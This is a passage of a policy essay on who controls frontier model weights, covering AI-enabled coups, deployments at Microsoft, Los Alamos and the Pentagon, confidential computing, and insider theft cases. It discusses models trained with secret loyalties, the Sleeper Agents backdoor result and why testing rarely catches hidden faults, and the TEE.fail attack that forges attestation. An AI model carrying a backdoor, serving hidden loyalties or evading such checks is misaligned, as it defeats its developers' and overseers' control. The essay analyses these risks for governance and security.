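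This will matter more as agents do more of the work. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent usage, used more than $600 of model output a day through coding agents, which would be more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher who uses agents that heavily is unlikely to inspect everything the agents start.

A count of who has access should include agents as insiders. If an assessment of Tarn's effective access omitted its coding agent, it would miss a route to the weights. Calling agents insiders is less useful for assigning responsibility, because it might suggest that they should answer for what they do. Someone at Tarn gave the agent an account, chose its permissions and decided how closely to watch it, and Tarn should record that person's name beside the agent's.

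### Exclusive use by a few leaders

Agents could also make a company's leaders less dependent on their staff. Tarn's chief executive needs willing engineers and administrators to carry out his orders, but he would need far fewer of them if agents could do their work.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that leaders of an AI company or a government could reserve the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons development. This might give them enough power to seize control of a state. Coups have traditionally required help from soldiers and officials who could refuse, and sufficiently capable AI could remove much of that dependence. Davidson and his colleagues also worry about systems secretly trained to be loyal to one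 person.

Control of compute makes this kind of exclusive use easier. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, and its leaders reserve 5 per cent for a confidential project. If each running copy of the model needs thirty chips, the project could run 166 copies. If each copy served 50 agents at once, the project would have about 8,300 agents, yet the other teams would keep 95 per cent of the chips. The executives who could refuse Superalignment's requests could also have approved a project of their own.

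*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that companies make rules against such misuse and enforce them on senior staff as well. It also recommends that experts audit models for secret loyalties, and that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems so that no small group has exclusive access. It asks governments to oversee AI companies more closely and to buy systems for critical functions from more than one supplier.

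Wider access conflicts with the advice to protect dangerous models by limiting how many people can reach them. The conflict is less severe if the independent groups can use the model but don't hold a copy of its weights, since they could still compare their abilities with those of the company's leaders. But more users would still mean more opportunities for misuse, as the Mythos case suggests. A company might reasonably give an outside auditor access before giving it to dozens of organisations.

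Company leaders may be able to escape the rules on compute use if they choose the auditors or can order an administrator to disable a safeguard. The safeguards therefore need some support from a body outside management, such as a regulator or a board that receives records of compute use directly. Even that may fail if the government is part of an attempt to seize power.

Sceptics can also object that the scenario assumes abilities nobody has demonstrated, and that competing companies with similar models would limit what any one of them could do. Competition is a real check, but it weakens if one company gets far ahead or if several companies supply the same government. Modest precautions, such as keeping records of compute use, seem justified even if a coup is unlikely, because they would also help a company detect an agent mining cryptocurrency or an employee running a private project.

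Removing central authority altogether would also be dangerous, since OpenAI's leaders needed it in August and September to halt work across the company. A company can make large jobs easier to stop than to start. Tarn, for example, could let any of several engineers pause a job immediately but require two people from different departments to start or restart one. An aggrieved engineer might abuse the power to pause jobs, so Tarn would have to record each pause and review it within hours.

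## Copies on the machines of Microsoft, Los Alamos and the Pentagon

OpenAI's leaders could halt work on their models in 2026 because the company's own staff managed the jobs. A developer has less control over a copy that another organisation runs. Microsoft has long served OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, runs an OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer. The US defence department has used Anthropic's Claude on networks that Anthropic cannot reach.

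### OpenAI's board, its staff and Microsoft

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal power to do this because it belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company developing the models. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

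By Monday Microsoft had offered Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned as OpenAI's president, their own research laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that if OpenAI disappeared, his company had the people, computing power, data and rights to continue the work. Altman agreed to return within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

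The board, like Tarn's chief executive, depended on other people to carry out its orders. To withdraw OpenAI's weights from Microsoft's machines, it would have needed engineers with the right accounts, and nearly all of them had threatened to leave. Microsoft would also have had a contract to enforce. But Microsoft could not easily have continued without the people who understood the models, and they were following Altman. The dispute ended before anyone learned whether Microsoft's rights and hardware would have been enough without them.

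### Microsoft's rights to the weights

The contract at that time also gave OpenAI's board the sole power to declare that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. After such a declaration, Microsoft could have kept using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

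Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement on 28 October 2025. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to research, meaning "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI.

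Weights are mostly on the longer-lasting side of this division. OpenAI says that Research IP (intellectual property) "does not include model architecture, model weights, inference code, finetuning code" or anything related to data centre hardware and software, and that "Microsoft retains these non-Research IP rights".

The exception is a model that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use, which counts as research IP. If OpenAI trained a powerful model in 2029 and never released it, Microsoft's rights to it would apparently end in 2030, two years earlier than its rights to a released model. It is less clear what happens if OpenAI uses a model internally for a year and then sells it. Glenn K. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, also found the boundary between research IP and other models unclear.

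The published terms give Microsoft a right to use the weights, but they do not establish whether any Microsoft employees can open the files, or how many, and they set no rule for deleting copies when the rights expire. If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI, the terms require it to keep its models below certain compute thresholds, which OpenAI describes as much larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time.

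Under one of the terms, OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models" that meet certain capability criteria. The word "now" suggests that OpenAI had previously needed Microsoft's consent to release the weights of its own models, though it had published its gpt-oss weights that August.

Microsoft (2026) announced the next revision on 27 April. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, and OpenAI may now serve all its products through any cloud provider. The announcement does not mention weights, but the changes will probably affect them, because each new cloud company that serves a model needs copies of the weights on its machines. OpenAI then has to rely on that company's technicians too, even if it does not count them as insiders.

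### Briefcases at Los Alamos

Microsoft's data centres are connected to the internet, so OpenAI can send new models to them and manage its services there remotely. It can't do either in the same way at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which helps maintain the US nuclear arsenal. In January 2025 the laboratory announced an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. OpenAI sells most of its customers only the use of its models, but it agreed to give the laboratory the weights.

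The delivery took place that May, according to Keating's (2026) Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The passage reposted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* describes an OpenAI representative arriving with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, at the time one of OpenAI's most capable models.

Because couriers carry the drives, nobody can intercept the files over a network, and the sender does not have to relax its egress limits for a huge transfer. The draft SL5 standard requires encrypted physical media for similar reasons. But the couriers have custody of a complete model during the journey. If OpenAI encrypted the drives and sent the key separately, a thief who took the briefcases could not have run the model.

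By August 2025 Venado had moved to a classified network, where researchers could use o3 for work on nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) described the machine as a shared resource for the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the government agency responsible for the nuclear arsenal. The Decoder reported that about 15,000 scientists at three of these laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, planned to use OpenAI's models. Read access presumably belongs to a much smaller group, the administrators who load the model onto Venado.

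The laboratory runs the computer and can decide who uses it. When OpenAI announced the agreement, it said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and take part in a selective review of uses. They might be able to work on the model in person if the laboratory let them. OpenAI presumably cannot read the prompts, change the weights or switch the model off from its own offices, because the classified network has no ordinary connection to the outside. To replace o3 with a newer model, OpenAI would have to deliver it and the laboratory would have to install it.

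The laboratory could turn o3 off at any time, but doing so would soon have become disruptive. Demand was overwhelming from the start, and Gary Grider, who helps to run the laboratory's supercomputers, told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". This dependence gives OpenAI some influence over the laboratory, because only OpenAI can provide the next version, but no power over the copy already there.

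### Claude on classified networks

The evidence about Anthropic is better, because the company and the US defence department had to describe in court what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

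Anthropic's terms forbade the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use it for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The department can exclude a supplier from sensitive systems by designating it a supply chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that he would give Anthropic this designation, and the company sued.

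Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memorandum supporting the designation that the company could "attempt to disable" its model or change the model's behaviour during military operations. In a declaration of 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model once it is deployed, or see what anyone asks it. By his account, Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it gives the model to the department or one of its main contractors, and the weights do not change after that. Claude Gov records a risk score for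 prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the scoring system cannot block a request. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits and could rely only on the contract.

Anthropic took the same position in a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed on 22 April, the company denied having any visibility into its deployed models, any technical ability to control them or any "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

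Michael's next declaration, dated 24 March, dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk of updates. The department's lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it could control the model, but the government had as strong an interest in showing that Anthropic could, and it offered no evidence against Ramasamy's account. Judge Rita Lin treated the point as undisputed when she ruled for Anthropic on 27 August.

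Her finding applies to models on national security systems. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, and the model refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the refusals. The commercial version also has safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity as it happens, so Anthropic keeps much more control over it than over Claude Gov.

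### Updates and the problem of testing them

The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might poison a future version of Claude by training it to fail or misbehave in circumstances that matter to the military. According to Ramasamy, Anthropic trains a complete new model to replace the old one, rather than sending small updates like those for a phone. Cloud companies and the department test the new model before approving it, giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people.

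These tests would probably reveal a general fault, but a rare one could escape them. Suppose a hidden fault appears in one prompt in a million, and the testers try 10,000 prompts chosen at random. Their chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = about 1 per cent

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, showed that a model could learn to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. The department's fear of poisoned updates is therefore technically reasonable, but it applies to every company that supplies a large language model. Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that Anthropic would poison an update, and she noted that many other suppliers of defence software could also try to add unwanted functions through an update.

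The appeals court reached a different result on 25 September under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The judges held, two to one, that the department did not have to show hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access or change the model afterwards. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also relied on possible updates and on past refusals, which Anthropic had already resolved.

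The two courts therefore disagreed much less about Anthropic's technical powers than about which of those powers the law covered. A developer decides what a model will tend to do or refuse before it hands over the weights, and those tendencies stay in the copy. This gives the developer some influence, but it is crude in a crisis because the developer cannot revise its choice after delivery. A host may be able to remove a refusal itself if it can read and retrain the weights, but it has to ask for a new version if it can only run the model.

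On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

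### Stopping a model and removing it

While lawyers argued over whether Anthropic could switch Claude off, government agencies began cutting off their own access. Within days of Trump's order, the Office of Personnel Management had blocked access for its staff, and the Department of Homeland Security was setting up firewall blocks. The defence department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining users takes much longer.

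Blocking access does not delete the weights. The defence department can search its own machines, and in 2026 it asked its contractors to certify that they no longer use Claude, but neither step rules out a forgotten backup. Anthropic cannot enter the classified systems to look, so it would have to rely on the department, which had called it a security risk, for proof that every copy was gone.

The table compares the three arrangements. The entries about decryption keys are inferences from how each system works.

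| | OpenAI's models at Microsoft | o3 at Los Alamos | Claude Gov on classified military systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machine | Microsoft | The US government, whose laboratory runs it | The department, or cloud companies and contractors that work for it |
| Who holds the decryption keys | Probably Microsoft, at least for the models it serves itself | Probably the laboratory, because the model has to start without OpenAI's help | Probably the department or its contractors, for the same reason |
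| Who can update the model | OpenAI supplies new models, and Microsoft has rights to the code for fine-tuning them | OpenAI supplies a new model and the laboratory installs it | Anthropic trains a new model, and the department and cloud companies test and approve it |
| Who can stop it | Microsoft on its own machines, and OpenAI for the services it runs there | The laboratory | The department and the companies that run the machines |
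| Who can verify deletion | Microsoft can search its machines, while OpenAI needs its cooperation | The laboratory | The department and its contractors, but not Anthropic |

The developers appear to keep the most control at Microsoft, where OpenAI runs its own services, and the least on classified networks. In all three arrangements, the host can stop the model by cutting the power, and only the developer can readily supply the next version.

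### What protected hardware could let a developer keep

Technology could change the handling of the keys more readily than any other part of this arrangement. Normally the host can copy the weights once it has decrypted them to run the model. Confidential computing avoids this by decrypting the weights only in a protected area of the processor, as RAND recommends at SL4. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, with the H100.

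Suppose Tarn sends its weights to a new host in encrypted form and keeps the key. Before releasing the key, Tarn uses remote attestation to check that the host's machine is in protected mode and is running software Tarn has approved. As the machine starts, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software. Tarn sends the machine a random number. The processor puts the fingerprint and the random number into a report and signs it with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have.

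Tarn checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old report from a machine that was once secure. The report also contains a public key that the processor has just created inside its protected area. Tarn uses it to encrypt the key to the weights, so only that processor can decrypt it. An accelerator needs its own attestation because most of the weights end up in its memory.

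This would let Tarn put a working model in another organization's building without letting that host read it. It could also give Tarn an off switch, if the approved software erased the key every 24 hours unless Tarn renewed it. Suppose the host had 100 machines with evenly spaced renewal times and Tarn stopped renewing them all at noon. Half would stop by midnight and the rest by noon the next day. A shorter period would let Tarn stop the model sooner, but honest customers would also be cut off sooner if Tarn's key server failed. The machines would also need a clock that the host could not turn back.

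Deletion would matter less, because the host could not use its encrypted file once the last key expired, so Tarn would not have to find every backup. Tarn would still have to trust that nobody had extracted the key or the decrypted weights before then, since an attestation report describes a machine at one moment and does not show whether copies exist elsewhere.

Most of the known weaknesses concern hosts with time and physical access. The H100 accelerator encrypts data travelling to and from it but does not encrypt its own memory. It protects that memory by blocking outside read requests and relying on the chip's packaging to prevent physical access. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack on the server processors that work alongside such accelerators. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a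 processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always had the same encrypted form, and these patterns helped them recover a key that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports.

Anyone with that key can forge a report. If Tarn's host did this, Tarn would find the signature valid and send the key for its weights to an unprotected machine. The researchers showed that the same technique could undermine the protection on Nvidia's accelerators. Intel and AMD responded that their designs are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. This supports Oliver Habryka's doubts about the hardware protections at the companies that host Claude.

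Tarn also has to trust its own programmers and the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the secret keys. Attestation proves which software is running but not that the software is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user extract weights through the model's answers, the machine will still produce a valid report while the weights leak.

Machines on a classified network cannot contact Tarn's key server. A courier could bring a new key every month, but the model would stop if the courier didn't come. Michael had accused Anthropic of having this power to stop a model, and a military customer would be unlikely to accept it from any supplier. Tarn could instead install the key server inside the customer's network and let it renew keys indefinitely. The customer's technicians would still find the weights difficult to copy, but Tarn could no longer turn the model off.

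## Employees who copied files in the Aleynikov and Ding cases

Microsoft and Los Alamos hold OpenAI's models under agreements between organisations, while an engineer inside a company has only an employment contract and permissions. Criminal courts dealt with a similar situation centuries before computers, when servants stole goods they handled for their masters.

### The butler and the silver

Under English common law, a person committed larceny by taking and carrying away someone else's goods without consent, intending to keep them permanently. The thief had to take the goods from another person's possession, which made the rule hard to apply to servants. A butler who polished his master's silver already had it in his hands. If he also had legal possession, he could sell the silver without committing larceny, because he would not have taken it from anyone.

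Judges avoided this result by holding that the butler had only custody of the silver while his master kept possession, so a butler who carried it off to sell took it out of his master's possession. The same rule applied to a shop assistant and the goods on the shelves.

The rule did not cover an employee who took property before it reached the employer's possession. In 1799 Joseph Bazeley, a teller at a London bank, pocketed a £100 note that a customer had paid in. The judges held that this was not larceny because the bank had never possessed the note. Parliament made such conduct a crime the same year by passing an embezzlement statute.

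The engineer who converts the weights at Tarn is in much the same position as the butler, because he handles the files for Tarn and on Tarn's machines. Whether anyone can possess a file at all is a question for property law. But if the engineer walks out with one of Tarn's drives, he takes it from Tarn's possession and commits ordinary larceny.

If the engineer instead copies the weights to a private account, Tarn still has everything it had before. The new copy is more like Bazeley's banknote, since it was created in the engineer's own account and Tarn never held it. The custody rule is therefore clear for the original file but offers almost no guidance on the copy.

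### Aleynikov's last day at Goldman Sachs

Sergey Aleynikov's case tested the law on this kind of copying. He joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2007 as a programmer on its high-frequency trading system, software that buys and sells securities within fractions of a second. Judge Fahey set out the facts for New York's highest court in *People v. Aleynikov* (2018).

Aleynikov had complete access to the system's source code. He could check out a copy, change it, test it and merge his changes into the version that ran every day, but he had no right to remove a copy from the bank's network. Programmers could not email code to themselves, and from home they could only view their office computers remotely. Each employee also signed a confidentiality agreement.

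In spring 2009 Aleynikov accepted a job at Teza, a start-up that planned to build a trading system from scratch, for $1.2 million a year, up from $400,000 at Goldman. On 5 June, his last day at Goldman, he ran a script that compressed part of the source code, encrypted it and uploaded it to a server in Germany. Goldman blocked most such websites but had overlooked this one. He erased the compressed files, backdated the script by two years and deleted the record of his copying commands from his own computer. He later downloaded the code at home.

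Goldman's security staff found Aleynikov's transfers about three weeks later. They could reconstruct what he had done because the bank's network kept a backup of his command history, which he had not altered. The two transfers totaled a little over 17.5 megabytes. Even under RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, they would have taken only about 44 hours.

### Why the federal conviction failed

Federal prosecutors charged Aleynikov under three statutes. The trial judge dismissed the computer fraud charge because Aleynikov had permission to use Goldman's computer and did not exceed it, according to Cybercrime Review's *2nd circuit holds theft of computer* (2012). In 2021 the US Supreme Court took a similar view in a case about a police officer who sold information from a licence-plate database he was allowed to search. The federal computer fraud statute is therefore a poor fit for an employee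 who opens files he has permission to open, whatever his motive.

A jury convicted Aleynikov on the other two charges in December 2010. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed both convictions in 2012.

One of them was under the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a crime to move stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth at least $5,000 across a state or national border. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit judges agreed with him that the source code was not a stolen good, because the Act requires someone to take a physical thing and the code was "purely intangible property" when he took it. They held that he had not assumed physical control of anything by uploading the code or deprived Goldman of the use of it, and that saving it on his own devices later did not turn it into stolen goods. They refused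 to update the ordinary meaning of the Act's words for the digital age.

Only one of the two reasons would have applied if Aleynikov had wiped Goldman's only copy after uploading the code. He would have deprived the bank of the code's use but still taken no physical thing. On the court's reasoning, the Act would probably not have covered this either.

The other conviction was under the Economic Espionage Act, which despite its name also covers ordinary theft of trade secrets. At the time, the secret had to relate to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. Goldman did not intend to sell its trading system, which was valuable because nobody else had it. The court held that code for a purely internal system fell outside the Act. Perversely, a company could lose the Act's protection by keeping its best tools to itself. An AI developer that reserved its strongest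 model for its own researchers might have had the same problem.

Congress closed this gap within months through the Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act, which became law in December 2012. The act extended the offence to secrets related to a product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce. Orrick's *500,000 Lines of Source Code* (2015), a commentary by an American law firm, attributes the change to the reversal of Aleynikov's conviction. Congress did not change the word "goods" in the National Stolen Property Act, so the amendment did not settle whether that statute covers the theft of intangible property.

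The distinction soon led to a different result for Samarth Agrawal, who worked for another bank and had printed trading code and taken away the pages, which were physical objects. In 2013 the Second Circuit's *United States v. Agrawal* upheld his convictions under both statutes, with one judge dissenting in part. Orrick's *Printing Hard Copies of Stolen Source Code* (2013) presents the printing as the reason Agrawal went to prison and Aleynikov went free, since the facts were otherwise so similar. Nobody would steal a frontier model this way, because a trillion weights, at a thousand numbers to a page, would fill a billion pages.

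### How New York convicted him

New York prosecutors charged Aleynikov again in September 2012, under a 1967 state law on the unlawful use of secret scientific material. Legislators wrote the law to cover people who copy a secret and leave the original behind, in response to a case in which thieves took a drug company's documents home, photocopied them and put them back. The law makes it a crime to make "a tangible reproduction or representation" of the material with intent to appropriate its use and no right to do so.

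The jury deliberated for eight days and convicted Aleynikov on one count in 2015. The trial judge then set the verdict aside (Conviser 2015, *People v Aleynikov*). He held that code inside a computer does not become tangible unless someone prints it, and that the evidence did not show an intent to appropriate. An intermediate court restored the verdict in 2017, and New York's Court of Appeals upheld it without dissent in May 2018.

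Fahey reasoned that the statute requires the reproduction to be tangible, not the code itself. Witnesses had testified that stored code physically changes a hard drive and takes up space on it, and a German police officer described removing two 400-gigabyte drives from the server. Fahey concluded that a copy on those drives had physical form. He therefore saw no conflict with the federal ruling, which concerned the code before it reached the server.

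Aleynikov objected that this reading makes the word "tangible" redundant, because all computer data is stored on a physical medium. Fahey answered that a person with a photographic memory could still copy code without making a tangible reproduction, but conceded that this gives the word only a modest role. His better argument is that Aleynikov's reading would have made it a crime to photograph a secret on film but not to save the same photograph on a hard drive. The intermediate court had said that under Conviser's approach, an employee could walk out with the code on a thumb drive without breaking this law.

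The argument about "appropriate" matters more for AI weights. Aleynikov argued he could not have appropriated the code because Goldman kept using it. Larceny traditionally involves taking something to the exclusion of its owner. But New York law defines "appropriate" separately from "deprive", and a person appropriates property by exercising permanent control over it. Aleynikov conceded that he meant to keep his copy permanently. The statute also refers to appropriating "the use of" the material, which Fahey read as allowing for "the simultaneous exercise of control by the rightful possessor".

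On this reading, two people can control the same information at once, and one of them can be guilty of a crime even if the other has lost only exclusivity. This suits a model, which can be copied without depriving its owner of it, much better than the federal court's approach did. But the ruling interprets only one state's statute, and Aleynikov never disputed that the trading code was secret scientific material. A defendant who had copied weights might well dispute it, because New York defines the term as covering a scientific or technical process, invention or formula. A trillion learned numbers could represent such a process, but a court would have to decide.

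### What makes a file a trade secret

Trade secret law mostly avoids disputes over physical things because it protects information directly. The federal definition, which xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer quotes, covers all forms of business, scientific and technical information if the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

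The definition applies to both the criminal offence that Congress amended in 2012 and a civil claim that it created in 2016. The criminal provision covers unauthorised copying, downloading and uploading, even if the owner keeps the original. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner.

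Security measures can be reasonable without being perfect. Aleynikov found a website that Goldman had forgotten to block, but the bank had restricted access, limited remote work and made its staff sign confidentiality agreements. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lists background checks, security training with a test, encrypted disks, a written security policy, two recognised security standards and software that checks for data leaving its systems. It also requires employees to return or delete confidential files when they leave and to let it check their personal systems.

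This is the company's own account, and much of it resembles the lower levels of RAND's scale. But a court considers whether the measures were reasonable in the circumstances, not which attackers they would stop, so a developer could have a strong legal claim over weights that a foreign intelligence service could easily steal. Stronger controls still help in court, because if Tarn lets anyone on the staff download its weights and never checks its logs, a defendant can argue that Tarn did not treat the weights as secret.

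### Linwei Ding and Google's chip files

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and software in Google's supercomputing data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he uploaded files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors alleged more than 500 files in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a later one, and relied on more than 2,000 pages at trial.

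The files described Google's TPUs (its own AI chips), its systems built on graphics processors, and a custom networking card. They also covered software that lets chips communicate and coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer. Press accounts of the case do not mention model weights. Someone with these files would have learned how to build and run a training cluster but would not have had a trained model.

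According to prosecutors, while Ding worked at Google he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's platform of ten thousand chips: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". When he was in China, he had an intern scan his badge to make it look as if he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

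For more than a year, the copies were in Ding's personal account on Google's own cloud service, presumably on machines that Google owned. Google had physical custody of the stolen copies, but Ding had the password. Cloud companies normally promise not to read their customers' files, so Google had little practical control over the copies. The employer was looking after goods for the employee, which is the reverse of the relationship that the old rule about servants assumes.

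A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, the more serious offence of stealing secrets to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the verdict on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" that he would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade secret convictions remained.

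The dates probably explain much of this. The Zhisuan document is from November 2023, and Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme later that year. Both came after the uploads had ended, so they are good evidence of what he wanted by late 2023 but weaker evidence of what he intended when he copied the files. An engineer who copies weights today and finds a foreign buyer next year could raise the same defence to an espionage charge, though not necessarily to a charge of stealing trade secrets.

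On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The prison term exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, and Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

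Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that five entities were sanctioned. Sanctions can make it expensive to do business with a company that has stolen files, which is useful where an American court cannot enforce its orders, but they do not delete the files.

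### Locating Xuechen Li's copies

A criminal sentence comes years after the copying, but a company that discovers a theft wants to find the copies quickly. xAI tried to do so by filing a civil suit against Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, who helped train its Grok models and had access to components across all of its technology.

According to xAI, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He renamed and compressed the files, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later with an offer from OpenAI, and on 1 August signed a certificate that he had returned everything. xAI found the transfer on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, 17 days after it happened.

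xAI alleges that Li admitted in writing, with his lawyer present, that he had taken the files, and that he agreed to let its experts search his devices and accounts. It says it then found that he had changed the password to the most important account on the day it confronted him, and that he claimed not to remember the new one. It also says it found accounts he had not disclosed. xAI counts model weights among its trade secrets, but its complaint does not specifically allege that Li took any. Press reports and later court filings refer to source code.

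On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case against the defence department, issued a temporary restraining order. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Li had three business days to:

- hand over his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information;
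- return any confidential material on paper;
- list every place, device and account where he had ever stored or opened such information;
- supply the passwords, and help to recover any he had forgotten.

The order also barred Li from deleting anything himself, because he might destroy evidence of where else the files had gone. He could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that all its information in his "possession, custody, or control" was gone. Because this standard legal phrase covers all three, the court did not have to decide which of them a person has over a file in a cloud account.

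Such an order is probably a company's strongest tool for getting copies back, but it still depends heavily on the person who made them to reveal where they are. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that Li also faced a criminal investigation. The US Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, so Lin let him identify the parts of the order he would refuse on that ground. She thought the bans on using the files and working for a competitor did not raise this problem. The list of storage places and the passwords might, and xAI needed these most.

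OpenAI withdrew its offer to Li. The restraining order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court or the parties extended it, and no judgment against him has been widely reported since. Lin dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and again on 15 June, the second time without permission to amend the complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take the secrets.

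The restraining order may have weakened xAI's case against OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by trade secret lawyers, points out that because Li never started work at OpenAI, xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used anything he took. xAI had good reason to accept this, since keeping the files from a rival mattered more than being able to claim damages after the rival had used them.

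A plaintiff who gets past this stage still has to prove that the defendant used the files, which is hard when nobody can trace a model's abilities to them. Courts have accepted indirect evidence in similar cases. After a former chief executive of the self-driving car company WeRide started a competitor, an expert testified that the new company could not have developed its demonstrated abilities in only ten weeks without WeRide's code. The competitor had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. In 2019 the court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction.

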